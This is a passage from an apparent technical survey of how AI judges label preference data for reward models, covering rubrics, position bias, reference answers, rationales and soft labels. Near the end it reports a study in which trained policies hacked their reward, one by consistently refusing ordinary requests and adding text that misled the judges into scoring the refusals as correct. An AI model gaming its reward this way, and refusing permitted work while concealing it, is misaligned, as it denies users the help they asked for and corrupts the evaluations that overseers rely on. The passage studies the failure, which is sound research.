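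### Agreement with humans

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of the two methods, covering 47 language varieties. People graded both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities, such as fluency or suitability to local culture. Eight AI judges then graded the same responses, either one at a time or both in one prompt. The researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the two grades rather than asking which response was better, so the comparison tests the effect of seeing both responses, not of asking for a verdict.

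They also ran each version with and without rubrics that people had written for the task. The table shows averages of the eight judges' published results. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge reproduces the human grades, weighting rare and common grades equally. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with the right win, loss or tie.

| | One response, no rubric | One response, rubric | Both responses, no rubric | Both responses, rubric |
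|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 22.3 | 26.5 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Preference accuracy | 39.1% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

Before rounding, rubrics raised Macro-F1 by 4.3 points when judges saw one response and by about 1 point (0.7 in the table) when they saw both. Showing both responses helped far more than adding a rubric, and all eight judges did better with two responses and no rubric than with one response and a rubric. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the other response gives the judge a point of reference, as a rubric does. Adding three graded examples to the single-response prompt improved Macro-F1 but barely changed preference accuracy.

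The design favored the judges that saw both responses, because the human annotators had also seen both together when grading. Any contrast effects in the human grades would therefore be easier for these judges to reproduce. This may explain some of the 15-point gap, but I doubt it explains all of it.

Other results depend heavily on the judge. Jiang and colleagues prompted one model to write a rubric and another to apply it, then measured accuracy on reward model benchmarks. With GPT-4.1 mini writing the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging, pairwise comparison averaged 71.3% and absolute scoring 42.1%. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, the averages were 58.9% and 57.3%. Guessing between two responses would average 50%, so the 42.1% probably counts ties as errors. Much of the 29-point gap may therefore disappear if a developer drops tied pairs.

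Weak judges may benefit most from comparing two responses. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small models were close to random guessing when they scored pieces of reasoning one at a time, but much more stable when they compared two. The reference labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, not from people.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about absolute scoring. On three datasets, including one about fear of immigration, judges that saw five graded examples and gave probability-weighted scores did at least as well as pairwise judges. These judges measured how strongly a text expresses one defined property, which a few examples can illustrate well. Overall response quality is harder to illustrate, which may be why examples helped so little with preferences in *MENLO*.

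### The order of options inside a rubric

Scoring each response alone avoids position bias between responses, but judges can still favor a position in the rubric's list of grades. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the order of the five grade descriptions so that every grade appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On the two datasets with human ratings, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description 29% and 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 26% and 28% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often.

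When a single prompt listed several criteria to grade, moving one to a different place in the list changed its average grade by up to 0.8 points on a 5-point scale.

Subtracting one response's score from the other's doesn't fully cancel the bias, even though both responses normally get the same rubric in the same order. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, once with scores averaged over ten orders and once with scores from ten runs in the usual order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may only be ties broken by averaging over orders, since repeated runs in one order tend to give the same whole number.

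One remedy is to shuffle the descriptions and average the scores over a few runs. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. The improvement was mostly limited to judges with a strong bias, so a developer should measure the bias before adding runs. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. For five of the six judges, bias was lowest on scales with three or five grades, and it tended to be higher with two or nine. Xu and colleagues did not train a reward model on any of these scores.

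### Reward models and policies trained on each form

Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of feedback. One learned to predict GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades, and the other learned from its pairwise judgments with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then sampled several responses from the small model Alpaca-7B and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This measures policy quality without the complications of training a policy with reinforcement learning.

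The result depended on how people judged the responses. When they compared each response with one from a reference model, selecting responses with the pairwise reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, while selecting with the grade-based model raised it by 5.3. When they graded each response separately, the gains were 4 points with the pairwise model and 5 with the grade-based one. Pairwise labels therefore had a clear advantage only under pairwise evaluation. A developer who tests a policy in only one format may conclude that one kind of label is better when its advantage comes from matching the format of the test.

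The experiment also changed how the reward model was trained, along with the question put to the judge. The grade-based reward model learned to predict the grades directly, with a different loss, so the result doesn't show how well preference labels made by subtracting grades would have worked.

The best-known evidence on whether to average grades for separate aspects or use a single overall grade comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses GPT-4 graded both ways. Ivison and colleagues used each set of grades to choose the better response in 60,908 pairs, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting set of preferences. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 61.0 with averaged aspect grades and to 60.3 with overall grades. Averaged aspect grades did better by about two points each on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, and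 slightly worse on factual knowledge, coding and safety.

A difference of 0.7 points could easily come from variation between training runs. Ivison and colleagues also point to HelpSteer, where 9,270 pairs with averaged human grades produced about the same result as 158,530 pairs from another human-labeled dataset (58.0 and 58.1). But the two datasets have different prompts, responses and annotators, so the averaging may not be the reason. The researchers trained a reward model on the averaged grades for a separate experiment, but not on the overall grades, so they did not test how averaging affects a reward model.

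## What the judge is told and shown

In both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring, the judge's prompt can also include detailed instructions, written principles, solved examples, a reference answer, search results or notes from human annotators. Some of these specify what the judge should value, and others supply facts it lacks. The largest gains below come from supplying facts on tasks where the judge could not tell which response was correct.

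### Detailed instructions

Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt, which essentially asks which response is better, with a detailed one that resembles the guidelines human annotators receive. They also varied the number of solved examples. The table shows agreement with humans on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, without rationales:

| Prompt | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
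| Short, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, one example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

When the judge was shown no examples, detailed instructions added 1.3 points on summarization, 0.7 on harmlessness and nothing on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that guidance helps more with summaries because they are more complex to judge.

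Instructions seem to do little to reduce judges' biases. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, had four judges compare answers to scientific questions. The Gemma and Qwen judges strongly favored longer answers. Adding a sentence meant to counter length bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged, so it can't have reduced the preference much. Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they told judges to ignore the order of the grades in a rubric.

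A list of criteria can also leave out the hardest part of the decision, which is how to weigh the criteria when they conflict. The pairwise prompt for the wine question lists accuracy, completeness and clarity without ranking them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that developers specify which attributes a judge should prioritize and how it should resolve trade-offs, partly because explicit priorities are easier to audit.

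### A principle drawn at random

In the Constitutional AI experiments, the judge receives one of 16 principles, drawn at random, for each comparison. Under one of them, it picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The stored label does not record which principle the judge received, so the reward model learns something close to the average verdict across all 16. If the wording of one principle makes the judge favor apologetic responses, only about one label in 16 is affected, but averaging would not remove a flaw common to all the principles.

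The researchers reported that the reward model behaved more robustly when the principle varied between labels than when every label used the same one, but this was a qualitative impression and they published no figures for it. They did test the number of principles at an earlier stage, in which a model revises its own harmful responses, and found that it had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

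The wording of the principles can also affect the policy. Policies trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions and accusations, and thought this improved the policy's behavior.

### Solved examples

A solved example consists of a prompt, two responses and the right verdict, and it comes before the pair the judge has to label. In the table above, examples helped only with harmlessness. Giving the judge eight examples lowered agreement on summaries by almost eight points. To check whether they had chosen a bad example, Lee and colleagues ran the short summarization prompt ten times, each with a different random example. The best run reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example. They suspect that the judge could already interpret the task and that the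 examples were a distraction.

In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reproduced Lee and colleagues' labeling method with Llama 2 judges, once without examples and once with one, and trained reward models on the labels. Adding the example lowered reward model accuracy on human-labeled pairs from 74.5% to 73.3% with a 13-billion-parameter judge, and from 79.5% to 78.2% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, including the one for harmlessness. Any one of these small drops could be chance, but their consistency suggests that a generic example is at best unnecessary.

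These judges date from 2023, and the results may not hold for newer models or better-chosen examples. Liu and colleagues give their judges the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight of the human-verified pairs.

### Answer keys for some tasks

A judge that doesn't know the answer to a question may fall back on style. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, ran into this at Tencent when they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. They had already told the judge to reason before scoring and averaged its scores over both orders. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The plain labels were good on open questions, but close to guessing elsewhere:

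| Task | Plain labels correct | Labels by task type correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Math | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% (same method) |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% (same method) |

For math and multiple choice, the researchers replaced the single request for a preference with three steps. The judge first compares each response's final answer with a standard answer. Any correct response then beats any wrong one. Finally, the judge compares the reasoning in pairs of correct responses. Pairs of wrong responses count as ties and have no effect on the reward model.

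Each prompt had nine responses, which form 36 pairs. If four responses are correct and five are wrong, the answer key settles 20 pairs, the 10 pairs of wrong responses are ties, and the judge ranks only the remaining 6 by their reasoning. The accuracy figures leave out ties, so part of the improvement may come from excluding pairs of wrong responses, which are hard to rank. The cost of labeling a prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

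Li, Xiao and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, then asked people to judge the policies' responses to 240 prompts. This is evidence about policy quality:

| Policy | Satisfactory responses | Preferred to the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | – |
| Trained on plain labels | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Trained on labels by task type | 65.0% | 56.9% |

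People preferred the policy trained on plain labels, although fewer of its responses were satisfactory. The researchers found that it won mostly because its responses were more detailed and better presented, and that the extra detail introduced more mistakes. For example, when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy added a long and partly inaccurate commentary.

The two trained policies differ by only 16 satisfactory responses out of 240, so chance may explain some of the gap. The second policy also trained on 1,000 additional harmful prompts. Average scores on four benchmarks are more convincing. After 360 training steps, the policy trained on plain labels had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4, while the second policy was still at 47.3. A version of the second policy trained without the additional harmful prompts had a best score about as high.

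More accurate labels did not always make the policy better at the same task. Both policies gave satisfactory answers to 5 of the 20 math prompts, the same number as the original policy.

### Reference answers

Most prompts have no answer key, but the judge can still compare responses with an example of a good one. In Bao and colleagues' method, the judge first writes its own answer to the user's prompt. It then receives the two responses and one principle, to make "the choice that does the best for humanity", and critiques each response before choosing. Its own answer serves as an example of how this vague principle applies to the prompt.

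Writing an answer first usually reduced position bias. On prompts about helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter judge's rate of bias toward the first response fell from 37% to 27%. The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, also became less biased, but it more often failed to give a readable verdict on two of the three datasets.

Reward models trained on these labels reached 78.2% accuracy with the 13-billion-parameter judge, against 74.5% for Lee and colleagues' method, and 82.2% against 79.5% with the larger judge. The reference answer doesn't account for all of the gain, because Bao and colleagues also asked the judge several times per pair and discarded close votes. Without the voting, accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points. They did not report reward model accuracy with voting but no reference answer.

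Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, separated the effects of the reference and the instructions for using it. They measured agreement with humans for 11 judges on five datasets:

| Prompt | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Existing prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Existing method, judge's own answer as reference | 73.3% |
| Existing method, GPT-4o's answer as reference | 74.0% |
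| New prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| New prompt, GPT-4o's answer and instructions for using it | 79.1% |

A reference alone added one or two points, whoever wrote it. The gain was larger when the prompt also told the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each response matched it. Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61% with the new prompt alone to 70% with the reference, while Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 86%.

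A drawback of these instructions is that they tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. If the reference for the wine question has no warning about dryers, the warning in Response B counts against that response, even though it is the most useful part. The reward model could then learn to penalize anything that the model writing the references tends to leave out.

Shi and colleagues also tested policy quality. They first trained two small models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts, which cost about $40 to generate. Each model then wrote five responses per prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, with or without DeepSeek-V3's answer in view. The best and worst responses became a training pair for DPO. These are the scores from the two benchmarks, which use GPT-4 models as judges:

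| Policy | AlpacaEval, no reference / reference | Arena-Hard, no reference / reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5 / 73.1 | 53.8 / 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 / 70.0 | 71.8 / 74.1 |

The reference helped in all four cases, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Llama gained 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. This difference is puzzling and makes the size of the effect hard to estimate. As with other DPO results, the effect on a reward model is unknown.

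### Search and code execution

Judges often have to assess claims they can't check. In Hou and colleagues' larger dataset, the human annotators could open the cited sources but the AI judges could not. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of cited sources raised a response's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points with the AI judges and by about 2 points with people. A reward model trained on the judges' labels might therefore learn to reward varied citations whether or not they support the text.

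Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges tools for checking responses. A model first decides which tools suit the responses. The system then searches the web for each factual claim or runs code, and a judge sees the results before choosing a winner. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

The researchers tested the system on pairs with a known right answer, so the results measure accuracy rather than agreement with humans. In one set, they inserted factual errors into one of the two long responses in each pair. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o picked the accurate response 63% of the time, and adding tools raised this to 81%. But a longer prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. The longer prompt alone therefore achieved most of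 the gain with far less computation.

Tools made a much larger difference for difficult programming problems. Without them, judges chose the correct program over a faulty one written by GPT-4 in only 26% to 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. The judges were also GPT models, and Findeis and colleagues suggest they may have favored a familiar style. With the longer prompt, running the code raised accuracy from 38% to 72%. But on hard math problems, the longer prompt without tools did better than every version with them, and on simple programming tasks, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

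Findeis and colleagues did not train any models on these labels. An ordinary reward model can't search the web or run a program when it scores a response, so it may be unable to learn some of what the tools reveal.

### Human annotations of other responses

Some judgments depend on social norms, which a judge can't look up. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) studied AI agents that write messages using private information from emails, calendars and stored memories. For 1,350 scenarios, annotators compared two messages, marked whether each leaked something sensitive or omitted something relevant, and explained their choice. A judge assessing a new message for the same scenario received both earlier messages and everything the annotators had written about them.

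Tamber and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With the annotations, agreement rose in all six pairings of four Gemini and GPT judges, from an average of 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions.

Judges that read the same annotations could also agree on the same mistakes, so a comparison with independent labels is more informative. The researchers carefully labeled 60 messages themselves. On leaks, the judges' average agreement with these labels was 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations of the scenario's other message. On omissions, it rose from 0.29 to 0.37. These gains are smaller than the gain in agreement between judges and come from only 30 scenarios, but the annotations seem to have made the verdicts more accurate.

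For preference labels, this method requires people to annotate responses to every prompt. It makes most sense when a developer wants labels for many more responses to the same prompts, since one set of notes can be used for all of them.

Tamber and colleagues trained three small models using an annotation-guided judge directly as the reward. They also trained the same models with a generative reward model that had learned from the annotations but did not see them when scoring. All three models produced a larger share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission when trained with the annotation-guided judge. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 28%, compared with 18% when trained with the generative reward model. The generative reward model had learned only from the preferences and leak labels, not from the omission labels or written explanations, which may explain part of the gap. The judges in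 the final evaluation also saw human annotations, so they may have favored models trained with the same kind of guidance.

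## Asking for reasons before the verdict

Besides giving the judge instructions, reference answers and search results, a developer can ask it to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. This is now common practice, but how well the evidence supports it depends on how capable the judge is and what the developer measures.

### How a rationale changes the verdict

As in the kitten example, Lee and colleagues work in two steps. They first ask the judge to write a rationale, telling it to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then add the rationale to the prompt and read the verdict from the next token. A rationale refers to the responses by position, so the judge has to write a new one when the order changes. Labeling a pair in both orders therefore takes four calls.

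A judge can also give its reasons and then its verdict in a single call. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes two nearly identical prompts for grading a response from 1 to 9, one for a short explanation followed by the score and the other for the score alone.

The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Without a rationale, the judge has to compare two long responses in the computation for a single token. With one, it can first write that Summary 2 leaves out the vet bills, and the verdict can then draw on that sentence. If *r* stands for a rationale that the judge might write, the overall probability that it prefers response A is

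$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

The two-step procedure uses a single rationale and computes only *P*(*A* | *r*). This probability is often close to 0 or 1 because the rationale usually already contains a verdict. Averaging over several sampled rationales would approximate the full sum more closely, but it lowered agreement with humans when Lee and colleagues tried it.

When a judge relies on one rationale, a wrong remark can also anchor the verdict. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge's rationale praised B for its "more comprehensive list", although the user had asked for only two species. After a remark like that, the next-token probabilities will lean toward B. A judge that the researchers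 had trained chose A, noting that B named three species.

A plausible rationale is also weak evidence that the label is right. According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), training a judge only to reach correct verdicts does not teach it a reliable notion of what makes code correct. A judge rewarded only for its reasoning may give verdicts that contradict its rationale. A developer who checks labels by reading the rationales should therefore check the verdicts separately.

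### Early results on agreement with humans

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of rationales with both short and detailed instructions. The table shows the judge's agreement with humans when it wrote a rationale, and the brackets show the change from the same prompt without one. Any solved examples in the rationale prompts also included rationales.

| Prompt | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
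|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no examples | 77.5% (+1.4) | 69.1% (+1.3) | 70.6% (+1.2) |
| Detailed, no examples | 78.0% (+0.6) | 67.8% (+0.2) | 70.1% (0.0) |
| Detailed, one example | 77.4% (+1.2) | 67.4% (−0.2) | 69.9% (−1.6) |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.8% (+0.5) | 67.4% (+0.1) | 69.2% (−2.4) |

With the short prompt, rationales helped a little on all three tasks. With detailed instructions, they helped only with summaries, and they made harmlessness labels worse when the prompt also contained examples. Detailed instructions may make rationales partly redundant, since both direct the judge's attention to particular qualities. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

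These results are for a 2023 model, and nearly all of them measure only agreement, because Lee and colleagues trained policies on labels from just two prompts.

Mahan and colleagues found a much larger effect with Llama 3.1 8B. Its verdicts matched the labels in UltraFeedback 68% of the time when it reasoned first, up from 52%, barely better than guessing, when it answered directly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 61% to 75%. But the reasoning judge also took a majority vote over 32 samples, so these gains combine the effects of reasoning and voting. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the 52% and 68% figures measure agreement with another AI judge.

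The gap on UltraFeedback disappeared after Mahan and colleagues trained the model on that dataset's preferences. The version that answered directly then matched 73% to 74% of held-out labels, and the best version that reasoned first matched 73.9%.

### Judges that reason by default

Many recent models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Often a setting, rather than a sentence in the prompt, controls whether they do this. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with this "thinking" switched on and off. Thinking raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 points and took less than twice the computation. Adding solved examples to the prompt of a non-thinking judge gave modest gains and took more than eight times the computation.

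Developers can also train the judge to reason in a particular way. *RM-R1* (2025) describes judges that write their own rubric before assessing a chat response, and solve the problem themselves before assessing math or code. These judges beat much larger models by up to 4.9% on average across three reward model benchmarks. Solving the problem first resembles having the judge write a reference answer, except that the judge has learned when to do it.

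More capable judges gain less from explaining their reasons before the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are with one another, which requires no human labels. Removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed the same or improved slightly.

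Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found a similar pattern with current models. Their judges read the log of an AI agent operating a computer, along with its last few screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels for 1,019 such runs, at two levels of thinking for each judge:

| Judge | Change in thinking | Gain in accuracy |
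|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | off to on | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off to on | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | extra high to maximum | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extra high to maximum | 0.4 points |

Stronger judges gained less from extra thinking, but the two Claude models were already thinking at length in the lower setting, so they had less to gain. The two Qwen models are a fairer comparison, and the stronger of them also gained less. Every judge had to write a brief explanation before its verdict in both settings, so the experiment measures what extra thinking adds to that explanation.

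For the strongest judge, the gain is about four runs out of 1,019, whereas just rerunning a judge with random sampling changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. A developer who already has a strong judge may therefore get little from paying for longer reasoning, although these results come from judging one agent's run at a time, which is a different task from comparing two chatbot responses.

### Verdict first, reasons after

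The judge could give its verdict first and explain it afterwards, to keep a wrong remark in the explanation from anchoring the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a September 2026 study, tests this order and two other choices by training policies with each.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own weighted list of criteria. In the standard version, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique of the response, and then answers true or false. The reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on four test sets. With two trained models, two judges and four test sets, there are 16 comparisons for each choice.

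All of this is direct judge reward. The researchers trained no reward model, and the judge never compared two responses.

Giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including two ties. The averages below, calculated from the published scores and rescaled to run from 0 to 100, show that the advantage depended on the judge:

| How the judge answered | Policy score, Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Policy score, GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
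|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true/false (standard) | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| True/false only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True/false, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| Rating from 0 to 10, with critique | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Standard, all criteria in one call | 32.9 | 34.8 |

Asking the weaker judge for its verdict before its critique was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, that order was best or tied for best in four, and changing the order hardly affected the average. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict that follows it. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the criterion before writing either the critique or the verdict, which would make their order matter less.

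It is harder to explain why judges do better when they give a verdict and then a critique than when they give no critique. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so the difference must come from the prompt's instruction to justify the verdict afterward, or from chance. Either way, a developer who wants only the label could use the verdict-first prompt and stop the judge before it writes the critique.

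The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models. Asking for the verdict first was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. Compared with the standard order, it led judges to recognize more of the criteria that a response met, but also to wrongly accept more criteria that the response did not meet. Critiques supported the verdict more often when they came after it, as one would expect when a judge is justifying an answer it has already given.

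Results for verdict first were less favorable in a test with a larger policy. When Qwen2.5-7B served as both policy and judge, verdict first beat the standard order on three of four test sets, but only by 0.1 to 0.9 points. It lost by 3.5 points on the fourth, so its average was lower. The evidence for verdict first therefore comes mainly from one weak judge.

This result may still carry over to preference labels better than most results from direct judge reward. With the weaker judge, putting the verdict first produced more tied rewards than the standard order in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the policies still improved. The improvement therefore can't come from having fewer ties, a benefit that would matter much less for labels. But no one has shown that the same order helps when a judge compares two responses and a reward model learns from the labels.

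### Ratings and batches

Replacing true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 improved the policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. The benefit again depended on the judge. Ratings improved the policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

Ratings and true/false verdicts may differ in order as well as format, because the published rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, while the standard true/false prompt asks for the explanation first. Comparing the ratings with the true/false runs that put the verdict first removes this difference and gives a clearer result. True/false verdicts do better in all eight comparisons with the weaker judge, and ratings do better in seven of eight with the stronger one. A weak judge may be unable to use an 11-point scale reliably.

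Ratings had no consistent advantage in accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, even though training on them usually produced better policies. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating earns partial credit for being close to the average rating of the three stronger models. A more likely reason for the better policies is that ratings reduced the share of tied rewards in every setting. Ratings would probably help less in labeling, where ties do less harm.

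Batching means asking about all the criteria in one call. It saves money because the judge doesn't have to reread the response for each criterion. However, it improved the policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons and lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings. With batching, the weaker judge accepted more criteria at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and middle. On science questions, its share of tied pairs rose from 33% to 57% with one policy and from 26% to 64% with the other.

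A batched answer also contains the judge's earlier critiques and verdicts when it reaches later criteria, so one mistake could affect several verdicts, though the researchers did not test this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B policy did equally well with both methods, so batching looks like a reasonable saving with a capable judge.

### Policies trained against judges that reason

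*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, tests whether training against a judge that reasons produces a better policy. The researchers chose one strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the reference judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used about 164,000 of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to give the score directly, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies against each small judge, again using its scores directly as the reward, and had the reference judge score the policies' outputs.

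Before this training, the Qwen3 judges usually agreed better with the reference judge when they reasoned. Afterwards the gap was much smaller, but the policies turned out very differently. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policy's score from reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | fell by the end of training |
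| 14B, direct score, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | fell by the end of training |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | fell by the end of training |

The 4B judge, which reasoned before scoring, agreed less with the reference judge than the 14B judge, which did not reason, but the policy trained against the 4B judge scored far higher. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning eventually received nearly the maximum reward from those judges while their scores from the reference judge fell, which is reward hacking. Using a larger judge delayed the reward hacking, and penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

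Longer reasoning helped too. Among 8B judges, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3 as the average length of the reasoning rose from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens. The judges that reasoned longest also generally produced the policies with the highest reference scores.

However, when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of the policies with the highest reference scores, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to treat the refusals as correct. These outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public creative-writing benchmark, on which the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. Policies trained against reasoning judges had therefore also hacked the reward, in a way the reference judge could not detect. Imitation is a likely cause, because a small judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses.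 Policies trained against judges that learned to reason without imitation did not mislead the reference judge.

The pairwise results are more relevant to preference labels. An untrained Qwen3-8B matched the reference judge's choice in 79.8% of pairs when it answered directly and 85.0% when it reasoned first. After training, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%, so reasoning roughly halved the disagreements. The reference judge also reasons, which may favor small judges that do the same, but the gain is large enough to suggest that a small judge should reason before it labels.

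Better labels would not necessarily stop a policy from learning to exploit the reward model. An ordinary reward model gives a score without reasoning, even if the judge that labeled its training data reasoned at length. The direct-scoring judges in this experiment were similar, because they were trained only on a strong reasoning judge's scores. They reproduced those scores well on ordinary responses, but every policy trained against them learned to exploit them.

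## Probabilities or verdicts as training targets

The developer can record the judge's answer as a verdict or as a probability. In the kitten example, the label can be "Summary 1 won" or 0.75. The reward model receives the same two summaries either way, but the two labels train it toward different scores.

### The loss for a soft label

Let *g* be the gap between the two scores, *r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*, and let *q* be the label, the probability that A is better. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the model's prediction σ(*g*):

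$$L(g) = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr)$$

With *q* = 1 the second term disappears, which leaves the loss for a hard label. The slope of −log σ(*g*) is σ(*g*) − 1, and the slope of −log(1 − σ(*g*)) is σ(*g*). Weighting them by *q* and 1 − *q* gives

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = q\bigl(\sigma(g)-1\bigr) + (1-q)\,\sigma(g) = \sigma(g) - q$$

Training widens the gap where this slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. It leaves the gap alone where σ(*g*) = *q*, which for a label of 0.60 means a gap of log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. A hard label has no such point because σ(*g*) never reaches 1, so it always pushes the gap wider:

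| Current gap | Slope, label 0.60 | Slope, label 0.75 | Slope, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| 1.10 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3.00 | +0.35 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

In practice a reward model doesn't fit each pair exactly, and similar pairs with opposite labels keep its score gaps finite. But pipelines normally record the more probable winner as the hard label. If a judge gives the same kind of response a 0.60 probability of winning in a thousand similar pairs, all thousand labels favor that kind of response, and the reward model learns a slight preference as if it were a certainty. If a developer instead drew hard labels at random, naming A the winner with probability 0.60, the slope would average σ(*g*) − 0.60, the same as with the soft label.

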